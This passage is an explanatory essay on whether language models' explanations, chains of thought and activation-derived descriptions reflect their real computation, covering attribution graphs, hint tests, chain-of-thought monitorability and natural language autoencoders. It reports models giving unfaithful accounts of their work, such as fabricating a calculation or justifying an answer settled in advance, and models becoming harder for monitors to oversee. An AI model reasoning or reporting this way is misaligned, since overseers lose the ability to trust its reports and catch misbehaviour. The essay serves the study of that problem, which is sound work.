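The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to ask the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59 and reply in one word. Its answer was 95. When they asked how it got that, its explanation was the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

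They also traced the computation inside the model and found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum and ends in a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out only the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer without carrying the 1.

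Haiku's reply correctly describes how to add, but as far as the trace shows, Haiku used a different method. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the two differ because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its ability to add came from adjustments to its weights. The question "how did you get that?" is ambiguous. People who ask it often want to know why the answer is right, and the school method shows that. But anyone who reads the reply as a report on the model's computation will be misled.

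### How to trace a sum

The trace is also an explanation, so it needs evidence of its own. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output on one prompt and of how they affected each other. They make it in four steps:

1. Train a replacement for the feed-forward layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, call it a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what the layers compute instead of rebuilding a single activation. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.
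2. Run the replacement on the prompt, copying the attention patterns from the original model. Wherever the replacement and the original disagree, add an error term to make up the difference.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. In an invented case, "the sum ends in 5" might receive 7 units from the feature for 6 and 9, 2 from other features and 1 from an error term.
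4. Delete the minor contributions and group features with related meanings by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed features in the original model. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

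The evidence for the addition feature comes from a list of academic citations in which the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active there, although the citation doesn't mention a sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. They also redrew the graph for the conversation in which Haiku gave its school-method reply and found the same addition features.

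An intervention's results can agree with a graph without being evidence for it. The technique holds activations in early layers at chosen values, so some of the predicted effects there are bound to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

They also estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from those successes. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and the graph doesn't explain why the attention heads attend where they do. Either gap could in principle include a carrying step that the graph doesn't show. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the two paths exist than that there is no third path.

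### Omitted causes, invented steps and settled answers

Haiku gave its account after the answer, so the account could not have influenced the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so this text can affect the answer. But it can also leave out something that influenced the answer, describe a step that never happened, or justify an answer the model had already reached.

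When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required cos(23423), the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the number seems to have been a guess. They couldn't rule out some computation that the graph missed, such as a bias in its guess towards the values that cosines take most often.

In another version, the prompt said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to calculate a cosine and then multiply it by 5. According to the graph, it worked backwards from the user's answer. It divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then wrote that number as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its chain of thought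 to arrive at the new answer. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, it found that the root of 64 was 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

Someone who read only the text would see the same orderly steps in both problems. Lindsey and colleagues admit that they chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, and an auditor usually doesn't have such a guess.

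There are easier ways to check whether a model settled on its answer before it finished reasoning. One is to cut the reasoning short or insert an error and see whether the answer changes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, cite work from 2023 in which the answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it did not depend on the steps the model had written. Another way is to train a probe to read the final answer from the activations while the model is still writing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes one such study, *Reasoning Theater*, which found that models can settle on an answer early and go on producing reasoning for show.

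Results from both methods can be misleading. A model may be able to solve a problem with or without the text, just as GPT-2's backup heads can replace the heads that normally do a task. Its answer would then stay the same when the text is cut, even though the model normally uses the text. A probe may also detect a first guess that the model would have dropped if a later step had contradicted it.

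### The hint test

Omitted causes are the easiest failure to measure, because a tester can supply the cause. The tester asks a question once as it stands and once with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the cue. The result is

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all switched answers

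Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples in which the right option was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on the new question, but they gave other reasons in their explanations. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used several types of hint, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* gives acknowledgement rates as low as 25 percent for some of them.

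More recent models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights and collected 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7 percent. Rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two models from the same developer, Qwen3.5-27B and QwQ-32B, had rates of 68.3 and 56.3 percent.

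These figures also depend on how acknowledgements are graded. The main results used a Claude Sonnet model as the judge. A second grading procedure raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate from 89.9 to 97.6 percent but lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's from 81.0 to 71.9 percent. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, although the choice of judge can hardly account for a range of 50 points.

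Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, used a gentler cue. They showed two small models, one from the Gemma 4 series and one from DeepSeek, real stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user added that they thought so but were curious about the model's view. The suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent and DeepSeek's from 72.3 to 62.5 percent. In samples of 500 responses to prompts with the suggestion, a keyword search followed by reading found 4 acknowledgements of it from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek.

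Those counts are minimums, because a response can refer to the suggestion without using any of the keywords. They also aren't acknowledgement rates as the formula above defines them, because they cover all responses, not just the ones the suggestion changed. Gemma's accuracy fell by about 18 answers in 500. The suggestion may have changed more answers than that, because some changes would have turned a wrong answer into a right one, but most of the 500 responses may have had no changed answer to explain.

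Im and colleagues have a way to find influences that don't change the answer. They run one finished response through the model twice, once after a prompt containing a suggestion and once after the same prompt without it. The response is identical both times, so any difference in the next-token probabilities must come from the suggestion. They then look for the activations that transmit this difference and check them by activation patching.

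Part of the influence went through text that a reader would skip. Patching the activations at the closing question and at "filler" tokens, such as line breaks, removed 16.2 percent of the difference in Gemma and 19.3 percent in DeepSeek. This was about 2 to 8 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens removed, depending on the model and the patch. Im and colleagues call that a substantial part, but more than 80 percent of the difference remains unlocated.

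The effects often appeared in word choice. In one story, when the patch removed some of the suggestion's influence, Gemma became more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious". The suggestion had influenced the reasoning, but a reader could not have known this from a single response.

### What a planted cue can and can't reveal

The hint test has an advantage over most of the methods in earlier sections because the tester controls the cause. If a model chooses C far more often with the hint than without it, the tester can tell that the hint influenced its answers, even without a theory of the model's internals. If the model's reasoning never mentions the hint, that reasoning is incomplete.

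Identifying which individual answers the hint influenced is harder, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose a model picks C in 10 of 100 runs without a hint and in 40 of 100 with it. The hint is then responsible for about 30 of the 40 C answers. If 12 of the 40 don't mention the hint, dividing 12 by 40 gives an omission rate of 30 percent, but this includes about 10 answers that would have been C anyway, where there was no influence to report. Among the 30 influenced answers, the omission rate could be anywhere from 7 percent (2 of 30), if all 10 of those answers are among the 12 that don't mention the hint, to 40 percent (12 of 30), if none are.

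A mention of a hint can also be misleading. For example, a model may write in its reasoning that the user's opinion carries no weight, and then agree with it. A judge who only checks for a mention would count this as an acknowledgement, even though the account of the hint's role is false. Users may also see only the final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites earlier evidence that models acknowledge hints at different rates in their reasoning and in their answers.

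The test's main limit is that it covers only the influences somebody thought to plant. A model that always acknowledges a user's opinion may still favor the longest option without mentioning it. A high rate of acknowledgment therefore doesn't make the model's stated reasoning trustworthy in general, but one well-documented omission shows that the reasoning can't be taken as complete.

### The same problem in people

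In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people explain a choice, they may be relying on the situation and on general beliefs about why anyone would choose that way. Šekrst and Geld compare such explanations with a model's chain of thought, which can also be coherent without representing the process that led to the answer.

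They also recount Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that Nisbett and Wilson compared individual reports with effects measured across groups. An average effect can't show what a particular person knew about their own reasons. The hint test has the same weakness whenever it counts every switched answer as a result of the hint.

Later experiments avoided this by recording each choice separately. In 2005 Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the photos. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. A follow-up study found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and ordinary ones, so careful reading would not have exposed them without a record of which face each person had chosen.

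This doesn't mean that people make up all their explanations. A 2021 study of the same effect found that people's reports drew on both internal evidence about the decision and misleading outside feedback, which had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished between saying what one is attending to during a task and explaining afterwards why one did something, which takes further inference. A review of 94 studies supports the distinction. It found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, while instructions to describe or explain one's thinking were associated with changes in performance.

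A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud, while Haiku's account of how it added is more like an explanation given afterwards. The analogy is loose, because nobody has shown that a model's text draws on its internal states the way a person's speech does.

Experiments on introspection try to test whether a model can accurately report its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the model's answer. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, and it rarely reported an injected thought when there was none.

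Naming the injected concept is weak evidence that the model detected it, because a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread whatever the question is. The evidence is stronger if the model reports that a concept has been injected before it has written the word. But a large disturbance might make "yes" a more likely answer to any question, so the experiment also needs control questions whose correct answer is no. Even a real ability to detect injected concepts would be narrow and unreliable, and it would not make the model's account of how it does addition any more accurate.

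### When the text has to carry the computation

The best case for trusting a model's written reasoning comes from the design of the transformer. A step that needs the result of another step has to take place in a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed. A calculation with 500 steps that each depend on the one before can't fit into 60 layers unless there is a shortcut. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer as part of the input, and the calculation can continue. On such a problem the text is part of the calculation, so changing a number in it should change the answer.

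This argument covers only what the calculation needs. A model could write out every step of a tax return correctly and still not mention that it chose a deduction because of a remark by the user.

Written reasoning has still been useful in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends using this monitoring alongside other safety methods but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

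As models improve, they can also solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability grows as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture.

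*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. An auditor who wants to treat a model's chain of thought as part of its computation therefore first has to measure what the model can do without one. The model may not need the written steps for problems below that level of difficulty.

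## Text written from a model's activations

A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, but some of that information may still be present in its activations. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe another model's activations in words. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Both write fluent English, which is much easier to read than a list of features or a circuit diagram, but is also easy to mistake for a record of what the model was thinking.

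### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build an oracle by training a copy of the target model, the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The researchers take activations from the target model, scale each one to the length of a placeholder's vector, and add it to that vector in an early layer of the oracle. The oracle then writes its answer.

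The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions a model received, for instance to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the place the activation came from.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested their oracles on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. This is good evidence that the oracle gets information from the activations, because the prompts didn't contain the word and the oracle was a copy of the original Gemma, which hadn't been trained on the secret word.

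Without these safeguards, a correct answer is harder to interpret. Because oracles are trained to recover nearby words, they may answer a question by reconstructing the text around the activation, which researchers call text inversion. Suppose a model working on a tax problem writes "Wait," and the oracle's answer is that the model doubts the tax rate it used. If the words "tax rate" appear just before "Wait," the oracle may have recovered them and guessed the rest. A fairer test would keep the nearby words the same, change an earlier step so that the model has a different reason to stop, and check whether the oracle's answer changes.

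Vague answers are also hard to grade. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so uninformative statements can pass a test that rewards only truth.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, by Li and colleagues, examines whether such tools convey information about the target model that a reader of its input could not have worked out. According to Denamganaï, they found that the existing benchmarks could be solved from the input text alone, and that the tools often reported knowledge from their own weights instead of the target's. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a tool extracted any information from the activations.

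The question put to an oracle can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simply rewording the question shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

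### How a natural language autoencoder works

NLAs, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, need neither a question nor a set of known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA turns an activation into another form and then tries to rebuild it, but the other form is English text. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take an activation h from one layer of the target model, usually in the middle or later part, and scale it to length 1.
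2. The verbaliser (AV) writes a description z of up to a few hundred words. It is a copy of the target model that receives h in place of one token's vector in its prompt.
3. The reconstructor (AR) reads only z and tries to rebuild h. It is a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear adjustment.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

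loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

E stands for the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same measure used for sparse autoencoders. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts that stop at random points and summarises each by listing the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This alone brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Opus writes the summaries from the text alone, and it is asked what the model "must be 'thinking about'". An NLA's tendency to write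 as if it were reporting thoughts therefore comes at least partly from its training examples.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions that led to more accurate reconstructions more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, training favours the second. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty for straying too far from the warm-start style keeps the text readable. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

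The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

### How false text can rebuild an activation

Take a model with only two activations, (1, 0) for "king" and (0, 1) for "queen". Suppose the verbaliser has the words the wrong way round, and the reconstructor has learned the same mistake:

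| Activation | Description | Rebuilt by its own reconstructor | Rebuilt by a reader of ordinary English |
|---|---|---|---|
| King: (1, 0) | "queen" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Queen: (0, 1) | "king" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both descriptions are false, but the two halves of the NLA have learned to use the words in the same non-standard way, so the reconstructor makes no errors. The loss is 0 and the FVE is 1. A reader who uses the words in their normal sense gets a squared error of 2 each time, compared with 0.5 for guessing the mean, (0.5, 0.5), so this reader's FVE is 1 − 2/0.5 = −3.

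False text can also pass the reconstruction check without a code. If the description of the first activation is "a king in a red coat" and the reconstructor ignores the coat, the rebuilt activation is still exact. The coat can then be a confabulation, and the loss does not penalise the verbaliser for including it.

Šekrst and Geld apply this to claims about what a model is doing. They imagine a two-part description in which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the second could be removed, or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it is scored on how close it brings the rebuilt activation to the original, not on whether it is true. They conclude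 that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation but not whether it explains what the activation does.

Training doesn't have to end in such a state, but a real experiment suggests that the score does little to prevent it. Denamganaï summarises the results of Zhang and Turner, who gave one NLA a normal warm start and another a warm start on implausible descriptions. After full training, their FVEs were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6 percent of the first NLA's claims plausible, but only 0.7 percent of the second's. Denamganaï notes that nobody had validated the judge, but the same judge graded both NLAs, and a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss.

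### Anthropic's own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of private codes when they rewrote the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased the text, shuffled its bullet points or translated it into French. It fell a lot when they shortened the text to two or three sentences or removed contradictions, but those changes also remove information.

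Denamganaï got a similar result with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. When another model reworded a description, the rebuilt activation typically moved only 2.1 percent as far as when Denamganaï substituted a description of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2 percent as far. About one rewording in twenty changed the activation much more, and it was impossible to tell which ones by reading them.

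These tests can find a code that depends on particular words or their order, but they can miss a consistent error in meaning. If the reconstructor in the example above also treats "female monarch" and "reine" as "king", paraphrasing or translating the text will not reveal the error. A better test is to give the text to a separately trained reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports this test on small models and artificial texts, which were made by filling the blanks in a template so that the truth was always known. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. For the blanks with a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction was between 0.53 and 0.89 with the NLA's own reconstructor, but only 0.08 to 0.23 with an independent one. True claims still affected the reconstructions from both. The result shows that standard training can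 produce private codes, but these models are much simpler than a commercial language model, so it does not show that the released NLAs contain them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined the content of the descriptions. They ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, and Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and compared them with the text. They report four main findings:

- Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA might get the dynasty right and then name a king or a source that the passage never mentions.
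- Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Both results are averages, and the effect on any single description is too noisy to be a reliable guide.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several of the last ten tokens were more likely to be true.
- The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

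Because of these results, they look for themes and repeated points in the descriptions and try to confirm findings by other methods. This is sensible, but repetition is weaker evidence than it may seem. Neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it can make the same mistake repeatedly.

Šekrst and Geld suggest that the score favours claims that are close to the activation, whether or not they are true. This could explain the result of the deletion test, because true claims are usually the closest. A false claim can also be fairly close, as a wrong king from the right dynasty is closer than an unrelated invention. The flat rate of false claims supports their reading, because a score that favoured truth should have lowered it. All of these claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't show how often an NLA is right about what the model is thinking.

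One experiment tested whether the text is connected to the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to finish whose first line ends in "grab it", and before it began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to suggest "mouse" instead. They used the reconstructor to rebuild an activation from each version, then added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a word that fit the new rhyme, usually "mouse" or "house". They admit that the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. The reconstructor can evidently turn words into effective edits, but it could do so even if the original description were wrong about a plan.

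### More useful descriptions with more false claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues measured usefulness and truth separately in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). To measure usefulness, they gave a language model only the description and asked it questions, such as which of ten passages came next in the original text. To measure truth, they gave a judge the original text and asked whether the text supported, contradicted or failed to support each claim in the description.

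They tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models:

| Target model | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be very useful for identifying a text even when most of its claims have no support in that text. For example, one text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its description gives three other names, all wrong, but a reader could still tell that the text is about somebody's real name.

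The strict definition of support explains some of these failures. If the model's activations represented something that the text doesn't mention, a correct report of it would presumably count as unsupported. But the definition can't explain the invented names, which contradict the source.

Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs with Anthropic's method and found that the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed flat. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and an index of confabulation, but half of that index measures bad writing, so the correlations overstate the evidence that false claims increased. The two teams used different models and judges. Neither found that false claims became less common as reconstruction improved.

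### Picking out an activation and picking out the truth

Another test is whether a description can be matched to the activation it was written from. Chalnev, who independently developed a method much like the NLA, found that a description could be matched to its activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. He took this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

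Denamganaï compared this kind of identification with a harder task, using the NLA's own reconstructor to score both. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each candidate description, and the description whose rebuilt activation was closest to the real one won. The correct description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2 percent of comparisons with a version of itself in which a single claim had been changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The 95 percent confidence interval for the second result, 47.1 to 72.8 percent, includes the 50 percent expected by chance.

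Even before the description is edited, the angle between the reconstructed activation and the real one is about 22 degrees. Changing one claim adds an average of 0.06 degrees to that error, while a light paraphrase that keeps every claim adds 1.78 degrees. The judge therefore penalises an accurate paraphrase more than a nearly unchanged description with a false claim.

However, the experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 percent of claims from a released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If the rate was similar here, many edits replaced one false claim with another, and even a perfect judge of truth would probably score near chance. The 60.2 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the reconstructor can recognise a true claim. The tiny change in angle still shows that editing a single claim hardly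 affects the score, whether or not the original description is true.

Dingeto reached the same conclusion with a larger sample. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a Qwen2.5-7B NLA and looked for a drop in the reconstruction score. The descriptions scored a high 0.84, on a scale where a mismatched activation would score 0, but only about 2 percent of the changes made a noticeable difference. The 2 percent is a minimum, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Paraphrasing left the score mostly intact, but hiding the content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend on the general subject of the text, not on the specific facts that an auditor might want to quote.

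### How much comes from the input text

If a description's success depends on its subject, a good summary of the input might do nearly as well. Work by Anurin, which Denamganaï also summarises, suggests this. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbaliser, though reconstruction quality fell by an amount equal to about 20 to 60 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to common-sense summaries of the prompt.

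As a baseline, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. One of their NLAs, which received activations from 12 positions at once, reached about 0.8, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. Scores for different models aren't directly comparable, but an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 is much less impressive if a short quotation can reach 0.64.

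Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions sometimes quote the input. They argue that an NLA can't copy everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the original texts are longer. But the baseline suggests that it doesn't have to, since a few words from the end of the text carry a large share of what the reconstructor needs.

The best evidence that NLAs add something comes from another experiment by Bazzani and Mossing. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, or the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away. They worded each question 32 ways, and Qwen answered each version once from the text and once from NLA descriptions of its own activations while reading the text. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions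 than with the text.

The NLA therefore brought out information that Qwen could not or would not state when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the same texts, so whether the information counts as privileged depends on who is reading the input. An auditor with a stronger model might learn as much from the text alone. The verbaliser may also have worked out part of the answer itself, since it is a complete language model and can draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain.

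### When longer training makes an NLA less useful

Bazzani and Mossing also followed their NLAs through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All of their evaluations improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the other scores went in different directions:

| Task for a judge who reads the description | After round 100 |
|---|---|
| Name a secret word the model was trained to hide | Mostly kept improving |
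| Name a concept the researchers added to the activations | Mostly kept improving |
| Tell whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Roughly flat |
| Tell the age group of a blog's author | Roughly flat |
| Tell when someone wrote a book | Declined |
| Find a plausible method for a maths problem the model answered without working | Declined |

The results are averages over 12 runs with four versions of the method, so the declines are probably not due to one unlucky run. The score for the maths problems warrants some caution, because the judge checked only whether the method was plausible, not whether the model had used it.

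Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLA may replace information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor more. A description has limited space, and a book's period may contribute less to the reconstruction than an exact phrase from its last line. Alternatively, the scores may be flat because the activations contain little more information on those questions. In either case, the NLA with the highest FVE may not be the best one for an audit.

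### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues found a more basic limit in the loss. When several activations fit the same description, the reconstructor has to give one answer, and the best it can do is to point towards their mean. With activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest possible average loss for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the mean of all the activations that fit it. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. The description "right or up" has the mean (0.5, 0.5), whose length is about 0.71, so the loss is about 0.59. The description "right or left" has a mean of zero and a loss of 2, the same as no description at all. Both rule out two of the four possibilities, but training rewards only one of them.

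The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "right or left" is enough to show that the original was right, so that description now earns a reward. The table compares Flow-NLA with the paper's own runs of Anthropic's method. Classification accuracy measures how well a reader can answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

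| Target model | Classification accuracy, Anthropic's method | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Anthropic's method | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions are about as informative as before and contain fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims are still unsupported. The new reward gives credit for more kinds of information without checking any of it against the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording. They also caution that the runs differed in other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

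Dingeto changes the target model instead of the NLA. In a method he calls decodability supervision, the target model has a second task during training, which is to keep chosen content readable from its activations by simple linear classifiers. The training loss becomes

loss = prediction loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets how much the second task counts. On the artificial texts, new NLAs for models trained in this way described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, the results were more modest. When the NLA stated that one of the chosen words was present, it was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a model without the extra training.

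A fresh probe was a better check than the NLA's own score. It ranked true claims above false ones with a score of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the extra training. Guessing would score 0.5. The probe still worked when Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. But developers have to choose the content in advance, and the probe had no advantage on other words. Patching the activations also barely changed the model's behaviour, so the content was present, but there was no sign that the model used it much.

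The most direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that compared each description with the original text and with several possible continuations. When they used the judge throughout training, false claims became rarer, mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, one description of a list of music genres began "Music listing involving release or artist context". Using the judge only for 50 extra rounds at the end of training worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer. However, the NLA got worse at naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

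This remedy is also limited because the judge cannot check claims about the model's inner state, so it is instructed to neither reward nor penalize them. Training can therefore make an NLA more accurate about a text that an auditor could already read, while its claims about what the model believes or intends remain untested.

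## What an audited model was thinking

Auditors have started to use claims about a model's beliefs and intentions, even though these claims are the hardest part of an activation description to check. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to investigate some of the model's strange behaviour. NLA descriptions often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to look for support for the findings. They found much better support for some than for others.

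### Russian replies, a rigged tool and a false flag

During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions named the right language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

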